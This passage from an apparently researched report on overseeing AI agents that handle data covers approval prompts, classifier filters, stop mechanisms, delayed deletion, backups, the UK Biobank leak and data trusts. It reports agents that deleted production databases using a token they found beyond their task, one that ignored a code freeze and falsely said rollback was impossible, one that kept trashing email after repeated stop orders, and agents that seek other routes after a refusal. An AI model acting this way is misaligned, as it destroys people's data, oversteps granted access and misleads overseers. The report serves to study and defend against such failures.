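| A tenth with four of the harmful requests | 4 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| A tenth with eight of them | 8 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A tenth with all of them | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Reviewing a tenth of the requests is better than reviewing all of them only if that tenth contains more than a third of the harmful ones. Reviewing a random tenth is much worse than reviewing everything. If the tenth is selected perfectly, one reviewer catches as many harmful requests as ten unhurried reviewers would if they divided the whole queue between them.

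A filter may be able to select requests that well. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage of the classifier flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. With the same error rates, a filter would flag about 93 of the company's requests, including nine of the ten harmful ones, of which the reviewer would catch five or six. But those rates come from coding, and a filter for data requests would have to recognise when a request has a plausible purpose but includes columns that the purpose doesn't require.

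The other 900 or so requests would go through without human review. The company would have to accept that a good filter might miss one or two harmful requests, and limit the harm they could do, for example by capping the number of records an unreviewed request can return. It would also have to send some requests to a person however harmless they look, because European law requires human involvement in certain decisions.

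Allowing the reviewer to override automatic blocks can let more harmful requests through. A filter like Anthropic's full classifier would block about eight of the ten harmful requests and four harmless ones. If the reviewer sees all twelve, can release any of them, and catches 60% of the harmful ones, only about five harmful requests stay blocked. She might catch more, since she would have 40 minutes for each request. Still, it would be safer to keep each block in place unless the requester can show why it is wrong.

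### The evidence for four remedies

Reasonable evidence supports sending people fewer prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, the share caught fell from 17% to 5%, which is what one would expect if prompts wear people out, although tiredness late in a session could have the same effect. Lee and Lee's limit on how many flagged drafts each dataspace approver may handle relies on the same idea. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This does not show that people examine the remaining prompts more carefully.

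The evidence so far is against leaving individual users to set their own policies in advance, even though this gives them time to think. In the first 94 participants of the overreach experiment, those who wrote their own policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those asked to approve each action. Only 16 people were in the policy group, so the true gap could be about 10 to 40 points. People in this group approved two-thirds of the overreach that their policies still sent to them for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cautions that this does not show that writing a policy made people careless, because their own policies determined which actions reached a prompt.

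In practice, users often write very broad rules. Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost any code to run. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest ones. A governance council that drafts limits, tests them on past requests and gets a second opinion may write better rules than a programmer who wants the prompts to stop, but the experiment didn't test that.

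Planted test cases are the best way to find out whether a reviewer is paying attention. The hearing-aid company could add 20 fake harmful requests to the queue over a month. A reviewer who catches 60% would refuse about 12, and one who catches 20% would refuse about 4, which is a large enough difference to act on. Approving a fake request must have no effect, as in Anthropic's test. Anthropic used planted commands to measure attention and did not test whether planting them improves it. Reviewers might look harder if they expect tests, or they might learn to recognise the fakes.

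Requiring a written reason for each approval has the least evidence behind it, and people can comply without thinking, for instance by picking "recipient entitled" from Purview's list. The Joint Research Centre's experiment is only loosely relevant, because it gave the professionals reasons and did not ask them for any, but it does suggest that having the relevant facts on the screen is not enough. A company could require written reasons only for releases and permanent deletions, where a reviewer has few enough cases to write something specific.

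Prompts would also be more helpful if they showed whether an action can be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends this so that people don't treat every action of one type as equally risky. A useful prompt for the head of sales might read: "This gives one analyst 6,200 patients' diagnoses. You can end her access later, but you can't recall what she has copied."

Refusing an agent's request may not keep it from the data, because coding agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. An access agent that can't open a notes column containing diagnoses might ask for the call recordings the notes came from. The refusal should therefore cover the diagnoses wherever the company keeps them.

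## Stopping and reversing an agent: two deleted databases and an inbox

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent ran into an obstacle, looked for a way round it, and deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent had not asked for approval, so nobody could veto the deletion. PocketOS could only try to stop the agent or reverse what it had done.

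### One call to Railway

PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

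To do that, the agent needed an API token, a secret code that lets software give Railway commands. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete volumes. With a single command, the agent deleted the volume that held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

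The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane read in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the newest copy he could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

Railway confirmed the main facts in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who deleted a volume from Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API command deleted it immediately. Railway's staff already knew about this difference. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how, eleven days earlier, a customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked for help on Railway's forum. An employee replied that the deletion was permanent because only the dashboard had a recovery window.

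### Where the accounts differ

It is less clear why the agent deleted the volume. When Crane asked it afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. He calls this a confession, but a model's explanation of its own action is generated after the event and may not describe what caused the action. The safety rule the agent quoted also concerned destructive git commands, which change a project's code history, and deleting a volume isn't one. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how the agent came to use the production volume's identifier.

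Accounts of the token also differ. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions. "Granted" is misleading, because Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the agent found the token on the user's machine. But Crane's claim that every Railway token has full permissions seems too strong. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one limited to a single project and environment, though he concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would presumably have kept the agent away from the production database, but it might still have let the agent delete a staging volume.

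Railway restored the data about two days after the deletion. Crane wrote that he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and that more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Both men later said that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of their connecting with each other. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates his post to 27 April, a Monday. Time zones could explain the difference.

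Crane's first post was therefore accurate about the three-month-old backup he had restored, but he was wrong that the newer data was gone. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups. The API command had also made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on screen. Abdelwahab reports that the customer got all its data back but doesn't say which copy Railway used.

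Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions and delayed the deletion of backups too. The customer from 13 April may also have had a recoverable copy. The employee who called that customer's deletion permanent did not mention disaster backups, and nothing in the forum thread suggests that anyone looked for them.

### A wrong answer about rollback

At PocketOS, the misleading information about recovery came from a screen and a line of documentation, but in an earlier case it came from the agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. According to SaaStr's own account, *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the agent had received eleven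 warnings in capital letters. It still deleted the production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. He tried one anyway and got the data back. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The second explanation is plausible, because SaaStr found that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks. The answer was in other documentation, quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025), which lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

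If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have permanently lost data that could be recovered. Data owners therefore need to find out from a source other than the agent whether its actions can be reversed. Replit has given its agent access to the documentation, which should make its answers about this more accurate, but the agent can still misread a page or miss a recent change. The PocketOS case suggests that support staff and dashboards can be wrong too. The best evidence is a recent test in which someone restored the data and recorded how long it took.

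Replit also separated development databases from production ones and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed both but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze, since a user who leaves it to get work done also lets the agent make changes again. The separation is the stronger protection, but it means a company should check whether production has its own rollback, because the documentation quoted by The Stack describes a rollback that restores the development environment.

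### Four messages in three minutes

In both database cases, the deletion finished before anyone could object. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, watched the deletion in her inbox as it happened. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an agent she ran on a Mac mini and controlled by chat from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

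Yue had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The same request had been working well on what she calls her toy inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit within the amount of text the model can process. The instruction to wait was lost during compaction.

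At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option" for trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. She stopped it by running to the Mac mini. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails and quotes her calling it a "rookie mistake". The posts that Willison reproduces don't include a count or whether she recovered the emails from the trash.

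### How much harm a stop allows

A stop prevents only the harm that hasn't happened yet. Someone first has to notice the problem, decide to intervene and cut off the agent's access. By then, the harm is

H = r(n + d + c) + b

*r* is the number of records the agent damages per minute, and *n*, *d* and *c* are the minutes it takes to notice, decide and cut access. *b* is the damage from commands that a system has already accepted and will finish even after access is cut. *H* can't be larger than the number of records the agent can reach.

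Yue had noticed the deletions by 6:00 and decided to stop the agent by 6:01, but at 6:03 she was still trying. If we assume the agent was trashing 100 emails a minute, it trashed 200 in those two minutes and more while she ran to her computer. A working stop button on her phone would have saved nearly all of them.

At PocketOS, the whole loss was *b*. Suppose Crane had been watching the agent with Railway's token settings open, and needed three seconds to notice, four to decide and five to revoke the token. Those twelve seconds would have been too long, because the deletion took nine. Quicker reactions wouldn't have helped either, because Railway's API checked the token when the command arrived and then ran the deletion. Closing Cursor a second later would not have stopped it. Crane actually alerted Railway within ten minutes, which is fast for a person but up to 67 times as long as the deletion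 took.

The hearing-aid company can use the formula to estimate how effective its own stops are. Suppose an agent deleting expired hearing tests misreads a date and starts deleting current ones, at 50 files a minute from a total of 20,000.

| Situation | Minutes to notice, decide and cut access | Files deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The steward is watching | 1 + 1 + 1 | 150 |
| The steward gets an email alert at work | 20 + 5 + 5 | 1,500 |
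| It happens at night | 360 + 5 + 5 | 18,500 |
| A circuit breaker trips at 100 deletions | None | 100 |
| The agent deletes the folder with one command | Any | 20,000 |

A slower agent would also do less harm. To lose no more than 100 files on a night when the response takes 370 minutes, the company would have to limit the agent to about 16 deletions an hour. But a legitimate clear-out of all 20,000 files would then take 52 days. It is usually better to let the agent work at full speed and delay the permanent destruction of the files.

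### A stop that doesn't go through the model

Yue's messages failed because the agent's software treats messages in the conversation as more text for the model to read. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, which describes a later version of the software, an ordinary message doesn't interrupt a tool call that is already running. If the agent has launched several calls together, all of them finish before the model sees the message. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* describes the same limit in its own agent software. Even after reading the message, the model may not obey it. Crane cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", after which the agent acknowledged the instruction and ran more commands.

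A stop command works differently, because software recognises it and cancels the run without involving the model. OpenClaw version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that cancel a run (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention Yue, but the choice of phrases suggests that her case may have prompted the change. Three of her four messages would now count as stop commands under the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*.

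However, a message has to match a phrase on the list exactly. "Stop deleting my email" isn't on the list, so it would presumably go to the model as an ordinary message. Exact matching prevents a message that happens to contain the word "stop" from cancelling someone's work, but a frightened person shouldn't have to remember the right words. A button is better, provided it also reports whether the agent has stopped. According to OpenClaw, a request in ordinary language gives no such confirmation.

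Chat also creates a problem of authority because, by default, a colleague can join a task that someone else started, and the agent continues with the first person's permissions. At the hearing-aid company, a steward could steer an agent working for the head of sales and so influence actions the steward has no right to take. Stopping an agent doesn't require borrowing anyone's permissions, which is another reason to keep the stop function separate from the conversation.

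### Queued jobs and delegated work

Stopping the agent on the screen may leave its other work running. The hearing-aid agent might already have queued the suspension of the repair staff, handed the warranty table to a second agent, and started a deletion job inside the database.

In OpenClaw, sub-agents keep running after the parent agent that started them finishes or times out. The full stop command clears the queue, cancels the whole tree of agents below the parent, and reports how many it stopped and how many it failed to stop, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. A narrower cancellation leaves the sub-agents running. Anthropic says Claude Code also has separate key commands for interrupting the current work and for killing background agents.

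Switching off the machine doesn't always stop an agent permanently either. OpenClaw automatically resumes recently interrupted sub-agents after a restart, even if someone killed the process. This is convenient after a power cut, but someone who shuts down the computer to stop a harmful task may find it running again when the computer comes back on. Cloudflare's software for building agents has a forced stop that takes effect immediately, but according to Cloudflare's *Sub-agents*, the stopped agent restarts the next time anything calls it. It therefore makes sense to stop the parent agent first, so that it can't restart its sub-agents by calling them.

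Revoking the agent's credentials avoids some of this because it works at the database and doesn't depend on the agent's software. But a system that has stored the result of an earlier permission check may keep accepting requests for a while, as Lee and Lee found with revoked sharing agreements. Revocation also has no effect on commands the system has already accepted, and it stops a background job only if the job uses the same credential.

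Someone also has to know which credential to revoke. Anyone trying to contain the PocketOS agent would have started with its staging credentials, but it was using a token that the company associated with web domains. Revoking a token also stops any other software that shares it, which gives people a reason to hesitate. A company can avoid both problems by giving each agent its own short-lived credential and keeping other credentials off the machine where it runs. Railway's newer connection for agents issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent with a forgotten token can still bypass the connection, so Abdelwahab's claim that it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

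### How long a deletion has to wait

Delayed deletion leaves time between the command to delete data and its destruction. When a user deletes a volume from Railway's dashboard, the software schedules it to be destroyed later, and the owner can cancel until then. The delay works only if it gives the owner enough time to notice the deletion, decide that it was wrong and undo it.

Railway's 48-hour window would have given Crane plenty of time if he could have undone the deletion himself, because he knew about it within ten minutes. If he had needed Railway's staff, it would have been very close, because the window would have run from Friday afternoon to Sunday afternoon, about when Railway recovered the data.

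A 48-hour window is shorter than an ordinary weekend, which runs 63 hours from six on Friday evening to nine on Monday morning. Over Easter in England, the break from Thursday evening to Tuesday morning is 111 hours. The Ministry of Justice's *Incident reports* (2025) record a data loss in a government data catalogue that staff identified at nine o'clock on the Tuesday after Easter. No AI was involved, and the timeline begins at that point. If someone had deleted the data on the Thursday evening, a 48-hour window would have closed on Saturday.

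The same timeline shows that staff discussed the options at 9:20, began the restoration at 9:50 and had the service back at 11:35. They also had to change the settings to remove a protection against deletion, so a safeguard can hinder the repair.

The hearing-aid company should probably set its delay at a week or more, and send the alert to a deputy when the owner is away. The alert also has to reach a person. Railway emails a restoration link after a dashboard deletion, but an agent tidying the owner's inbox could trash that email.

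Every route to deletion needs the delay, and the agent's credentials must not let it shorten that delay. Railway had built a good delay for the dashboard but left one older route without it. The company should also remove access to the data as soon as the delay starts. If the head of sales orders the deletion of the diagnoses pasted into the notes column, nobody should be able to read them during the extra week.

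### Backups, snapshots and replicas

Delaying the deletion of a volume doesn't stop the data inside it from being deleted separately. *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad, 2026) describes how a command run within the database deleted a business's booking, customer and financial records. The volume was intact, so from Railway's point of view nothing had gone wrong. The customer was told on the forum that the safeguards behind the PocketOS recovery didn't apply. They had to try to rebuild the data from the database's log of changes, and complained that Railway's post about PocketOS had suggested more protection than existed.

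Protecting against that kind of error requires copies of the data. A snapshot records the state of a volume or database at one moment, and is quick to make and restore. But one command can destroy both the data and the snapshot if they are on the same volume or if the same credential can delete them. A replica is a second live copy that follows every change, including deletions, so it protects against a broken disk but not a bad command.

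A backup is safest with a different provider. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted an Australian fund's infrastructure. Copies in another region didn't prevent the loss, but a third-party backup saved the fund's data. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took its service offline. A Railway customer whose only backup was on Railway would have had to wait until service returned.

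The age of the backups also matters. According to Railway's *Backups*, the service keeps daily backups for six days and weekly ones for 27. Suppose an agent overwrites 200 patients' hearing-test results and a clinic notices ten days later. Every remaining daily backup contains the wrong results, so the company has to use a weekly one, which may be up to seven days older than the error. The company should copy only the 200 results from that backup, because restoring the whole database would discard everything its staff had entered since.

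Restoring data can take much longer than deleting it. In April 2022, 775 customers of the software company Atlassian lost access to its products, some for up to 14 days, although Atlassian (2022) reports that none lost more than five minutes of data. A hospital that lost access to its records for two weeks could be unable to treat patients properly during that time, even if it later recovered every record.

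Restoring a database can also undo decisions that people meant to keep. Suppose the hearing-aid company permanently ends an analyst's access and deletes some diagnoses on Tuesday. If it then restores Monday's data and permissions, the analyst regains access and the diagnoses come back. The company needs a separate list of such decisions, and someone has to apply them again before anyone uses the restored system.

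### Repairs that aren't reversals

When nobody can restore the earlier state, people can sometimes take a compensating action, a new step that offsets the effect of the first. Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and email confirmations. This worked to some extent because other systems held records of the same events.

Those other systems had also changed in the meantime. The payment company Stripe was still billing newer customers who were missing from the three-month-old database. When Railway recovered Friday's data, PocketOS presumably had to merge it with whatever the firms had entered over the weekend. A reversal gets harder the longer people keep working, which is a good reason to pause changes to the affected records while someone finds out what can be recovered.

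Some compensating actions depend on someone else's cooperation. A company can refund a customer it charged by mistake, but if its agent pays the wrong supplier, the company may have to ask for the money back, and the request might fail. Returning money also doesn't undo the harm to a small firm that couldn't pay its rent in the meantime.

Stopping the agent, restoring a backup or getting a refund can't undo a disclosure, such as an email that sends patients' diagnoses to a marketing firm. It would help if the company held outgoing files for an hour, as it holds deletions for a week. Once a file is sent, the company can only warn the patients and ask the firm to delete its copy.

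## Data access committees and trustees: what an algorithm may decide

Nobody can recall a file after it is sent, so the decision to release it matters most. For genomic and health data used in research, a data access committee usually makes that decision. The committee is a group of people who judge whether a researcher may use a dataset for a stated purpose. The people whose data is in the dataset agreed to certain uses, often years earlier, and the committee works out whether a new project is one of them.

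### What the committee checks

Suppose the hearing-aid company wants to study the genes behind inherited deafness, using data held by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* describes how such requests are usually handled. A signing official at the company reviews the request first. An NIH committee then checks it against the dataset's data use limitations, which set out what researchers may do with the data. If the committee approves, the company's researchers must also accept the NIH's data-sharing policy.

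Deciding on a data access request means judging whether the person asking is a legitimate user and whether the project fits the participants' consent (*Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards*). Software can help with both judgments if the user has a verified identity and the consent terms are machine-readable.

Some committees also decide whether research is in the public interest, which no consent form settles. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on 500,000 British volunteers, requires research to be health-related and in the public interest. According to its Oversight Committee's June 2026 report (UK Biobank, 2026), staff check each applicant's background and run the names through sanctions-checking software. An ethics centre reviews the applications, and the access committee can refer difficult ones to ethics advisers or a panel of participants.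 The sanctions check is easy to automate, but deciding what is in the public interest requires judgement.

### Consent terms as codes

The Data Use Ontology (DUO) is a standard vocabulary for describing how participants have allowed their data to be used. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which sets standards for sharing genomic data, approved it in 2019. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* explains that repositories attach DUO terms to their datasets so that researchers can check, before applying for access, which ones they could use.

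The terms form a hierarchy. "Health or medical or biomedical research" is a narrower kind of "general research use", so a dataset open to general research is also open to a medical study. But a dataset limited to medical research is closed to a study of ancient migration. Other terms add conditions, such as non-profit use only. A request matches if its purpose is the same as or narrower than the permitted one and it meets every condition.

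Suppose the participants in the deafness study agreed to research on hearing disorders by non-profit users:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A university studies inherited deafness | Match | Inherited deafness is a hearing disorder |
| The hearing-aid company studies inherited deafness | No match | The use is commercial |
| A university studies dementia | No match | Dementia is not a hearing disorder |
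| A university studies whether hearing loss leads to dementia | Depends on the code | The study could count as research on either |

As the last request shows, someone still has to decide what the study is about, and the software only works out the consequences. The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, built a system on DUO in which researchers assign the codes to their own requests. They have an obvious reason to choose "hearing disorder", so someone on the committee should read the proposal to check whether the codes describe it fairly.

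### The Broad Institute's test

The Broad Institute's Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) shows the coded terms to a committee and also runs them through an algorithm meant to reproduce the committee's decision. People still lead the committees, according to *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*.

Cabili and colleagues (2021) compared the algorithm with a committee in *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight*. They could express 118 of 123 sets of data use limitations, and all 52 research proposals they examined, in DUO terms. The algorithm agreed with the committee's manual review in every case.

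There were therefore no disagreements to explain. The difficulties arose earlier, with the five sets of limitations that didn't fit the vocabulary. The result is good evidence that the matching works once the codes are right, but weaker evidence about rare errors. If the 52 proposals count as independent tests, the true rate of disagreement could still be almost 6%. Agreement also doesn't show that either decision was correct, since a committee and an algorithm working from the same wrong code would make the same mistake.

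Data access committee members seem to want software more for record keeping than for speed. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a global survey, found that 86% of respondents named record keeping and auditability as a benefit of using software in their work, 71% named consistency, and 63% named shorter processing times.

A language model could read a proposal and suggest codes, a step that DUOS leaves to people. This would be useful, but the match would depend on how the model interprets a text written by someone who wants access. The committee could let the software refuse clear mismatches, with a right of appeal, and approve clear matches for low-sensitivity data. The committee itself should decide on the dementia study.

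### How data left UK Biobank

Data can spread beyond the people a committee approved, even when the approval was correct. On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank checked more than 160 listings and found three that appeared to offer data on individual participants, without names or other direct identifiers. Alibaba removed them, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

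UK Biobank's Oversight Committee traced the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In one case, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. In another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The third case remains partly unexplained. These explanations come largely from the hospitals, and the committee acknowledges that UK Biobank could not verify them independently. The committee consisted of UK Biobank's own board members and advisers, although it hired an outside risk expert.

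The government's first account came on 23 April, when the technology minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that this was "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organisation", as quoted in Financial Express' *Medical data of half a million British volunteers put up for sale*. The later report supports his claim that the organisation was accredited, but not that the download was legitimate, because in 2024 UK Biobank had stopped allowing most researchers to take participants' data off its platform.

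Software enforced only part of that ban:

| Control | Who or what applied it | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of researchers | UK Biobank staff, partly with software | Unvetted people used vetted people's accounts |
| Block on downloading the files UK Biobank supplied | Software | It didn't cover files that researchers had created |
| Ban on exporting participants' data as "results" | Contract and training | It relied on researchers to comply |
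| Alerts about unusual downloads | The platform's provider | They came after the download |
| Searches for exposed data online | An outside service | They missed the listings |

Researchers need to export their results to publish them, so the platform let them download files they had created. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone modified participants' data and then exported it this way. An AI agent using a researcher's valid login on an approved project could have done the same with a file labelled as results.

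Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight has to continue after a committee grants access. That seems right, and it means better matching has limits. Even if DUOS had compared these projects perfectly with the participants' consent, the data would still have left.

### Who suspended access

People decided to suspend access, though it isn't clear whose idea it was. One part of the Oversight Committee's report describes the suspension as a government request, as Murray did. Another part lists it among steps that UK Biobank suggested and the government agreed to. UK Biobank suspended access on 23 April, ending analyses that were still running, and then emailed 28,582 researchers.

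That was nine days after the tip-off. The chief executive heard on the second day but the full board only on the eighth, a delay the Oversight Committee criticised. Such incidents must now be reported to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours. Escalation failed between groups of people, and no rule about when software must refer a decision to a person would have fixed that.

The interim suspension lasted far longer than planned. UK Biobank first told researchers to expect the platform back in early May. In *UKB-RAP*, its chief executive, Collins (2026), later announced a phased reopening from September, with no downloads at first and a six-month extension for every project. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), he wrote on 22 October that an independent firm had confirmed the platform's security and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government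 and the bodies that control the health data. Meanwhile, researchers had complained that the suspension threatened their thesis deadlines and funding milestones.

The reopening plan suggests a milder measure. If UK Biobank could have switched off all downloads on 14 April and left the analyses running, it would have closed the route the sellers had used without stopping everyone's work. The hearing-aid company had a similar choice between masking one column and locking out forty analysts.

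The action against the hospitals also mixed temporary and final measures. In April, The Straits Times' *‘Unacceptable abuse’* reported that UK Biobank had suspended three institutions. By June it had "banned" them, although the investigation into two of the hospitals was still open. A dataset that one of these two obtained from the seller came from a different project, although a screenshot in the listing showed identifiers from the hospital's own project. The Oversight Committee wrote that UK Biobank might revisit that ban once the investigation ended. A ban on those terms is an interim measure and should have a review date.

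Penalties on institutions also affect people who did nothing wrong. UK Biobank has separately suspended a major US university because one of its researchers was careless with data. This may be justified, since an institution can supervise its staff in ways UK Biobank can't. But a matching rule can't determine how much collective punishment is fair.

### An algorithm that checks what leaves

UK Biobank plans to add an output checker, or airlock, to its platform. Researchers will submit the files they want to take off the platform, and the checker will look for data on individual participants. Work on the checker began before the incident because UK Biobank had agreed not to offer researchers GP records on the platform until such a check existed.

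Staff will check files at first, but their capacity is limited. UK Biobank estimates that a fully manual system would need more than 80 full-time employees, so it is also buying an AI-enabled "decision engine" to judge files and reduce the need for human review. The report gives both early 2027 and April to June 2027 as the expected date. If the engine cleared nine files in ten and the rest took no longer than average to check, about eight people could handle them.

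An algorithm is better suited to checking whether a file contains participants' data than to judging the public interest. The question of whether a table has one row per participant has a definite answer, and people can test the algorithm by submitting files that they know contain participants' data. Some of these files should be designed to look like ordinary results, because someone who wanted to sell the data would disguise it that way.

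Clearing a file releases it, and a mistaken release cannot be undone. It would be reasonable to let an algorithm block files on its own, with a right of appeal to a person, but to clear only simple summaries of large groups.

 

Trained AI models are harder to check than tables. The Oversight Committee warns that someone could prompt a model to reproduce the participants' data it was trained on. A reviewer can't tell from the model's weights whether this is possible, so human review would achieve little, and keeping the models on the platform would be safer.

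The committee expects that an incident like this "should no longer be possible" once a checker is in place, but that can apply only to data still on the platform. In April 2026, about 1,200 projects still held data downloaded under the old rules, and about 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting theirs.

### What a trustee has to decide

A data access committee mostly checks whether participants allowed a use, while a fiduciary trustee must also judge whether the use is good for them. *Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposes that people pool their legal rights over their personal data in a trust. The trustees would exercise those rights under the trust's terms, with undivided loyalty to the members. The paper calls for many such trusts with different aims, so that people can choose one and later switch.

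Suppose the hearing-aid company's patients form a trust that permits health research, and an insurer offers to fund a study of hearing loss and accidents at work. The DUO codes match, so the trustee may approve the study, but she still has to decide whether to. A loyal trustee might refuse because the results could raise the patients' premiums, or might agree on condition that the insurer never uses the results for pricing.

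The Trustee Act 2000 requires trustees in England and Wales to use reasonable care and skill in many of their functions, and sets a higher standard for professionals. Under this duty, a data trustee would probably have to find out how often an agent's assessments are wrong before relying on them.

The Act lets trustees appoint someone else to carry out many of their functions, but not to decide whether or how to distribute the trust's assets. It is unclear whether granting access to data would count as distributing assets. It could resemble letting a house, which is management, or giving away part of the estate. The document that sets up the trust can reduce this uncertainty by listing the decisions trustees must make themselves.

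An AI agent isn't an "agent" in this legal sense, because the Act lets trustees authorise a person, and software is not a person. The trustees could appoint the company that runs the software, but they would then have to keep the arrangement under review. If they use the software themselves, it is a tool and they are making the decision.

### Signing without reading

A trustee who approves whatever the software recommends has probably not exercised her discretion. In *Turner v Turner*, an English case from 1984, a man had made some relatives the trustees of a family settlement. For years they signed the documents he gave them, without understanding that they had a choice. The court set their decisions aside because the trustees had never considered them. The same reasoning seems to apply to trustees who sign whatever a language model recommends without considering it.

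But trustees may rely on advice. In *Pitt v Holt* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that trustees who act on apparently competent professional advice do not breach their duty merely because the advice is wrong. If the trustee reads the agent's assessment of the insurer's study, asks what the insurer could do with the results, and then accepts the recommendation, she has exercised her discretion, even if the assessment contains an error she couldn't reasonably have noticed. It is less clear that a court would treat a language model as a competent adviser. Evidence of its accuracy on similar requests would help to show competence, but a statement of confidence in the assessment itself would not.

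A harder case is a standing rule, where the trustees might tell the software to approve every university study whose codes match. They would have considered the rule, but trustees generally may not commit in advance to how they will use a discretion. The trust's founders can avoid this problem by stating in the terms that any university study with matching codes must get access. The software then carries out the founders' decision, and the trustees have nothing left to decide. However, nobody can then refuse a study that matches the codes but would harm the members.

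English trustees generally don't have to give reasons for discretionary decisions, so it is difficult to prove that a trustee didn't consider one. A log could help the members prove it. If it records that a trustee approved forty releases in two minutes, she would struggle to argue that she considered each one.

### What members can do about a bad decision

Members of a trust can ask a court to forbid a release, set a decision aside, remove a trustee or order her to pay compensation. These remedies developed mainly for money and land. If a trustee wrongly transfers a house, a court can often get it back, but setting aside a release of health records leaves the recipient with the copies. Compensation is also difficult to obtain, because the patients may be unable to show a financial loss. The most useful remedy is an order made before the release, but members can ask for one only if they know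 a release is planned. A data trust could announce each planned release a week ahead, with an exception for urgent medical uses.

In *Can we trust trust-based data governance models?*, van der Sloot and Keymolen (2022) are sceptical of the whole approach. They warn that handing decisions to an independent party carries its own dangers, and that data trusts in particular may have far-reaching consequences. The data subject no longer decides, and the party who does may weigh the general interest alongside hers. An agent that drafts the trustee's decisions would move her one step further from them. But few people have time to judge every request for their records, so the realistic alternative to a trustee is often a consent form they don't read.

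Garrido Merchán (2026), in *The Dignity-Centric Stack*, objects to relying on regulators, courts and licensed trustees for enforcement. He argues that states conduct surveillance themselves and that fiduciary law has historically protected wealth. He would move enforcement to institutions that their participants govern on equal terms, including cooperative data trusts. Their authority would rest on participants' continuing, revocable consent. He concedes that whoever supplies such an institution's resources can still capture it, and that it has no recourse against a state determined to override it.

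In a cooperative built on revocable consent, a member who loses a vote can still leave and withdraw her data from future use. The threat of withdrawal might keep the managers honest if enough members were willing to act on it. UK Biobank is a charity, not a cooperative, but its participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, so it offers some evidence of how many people do.

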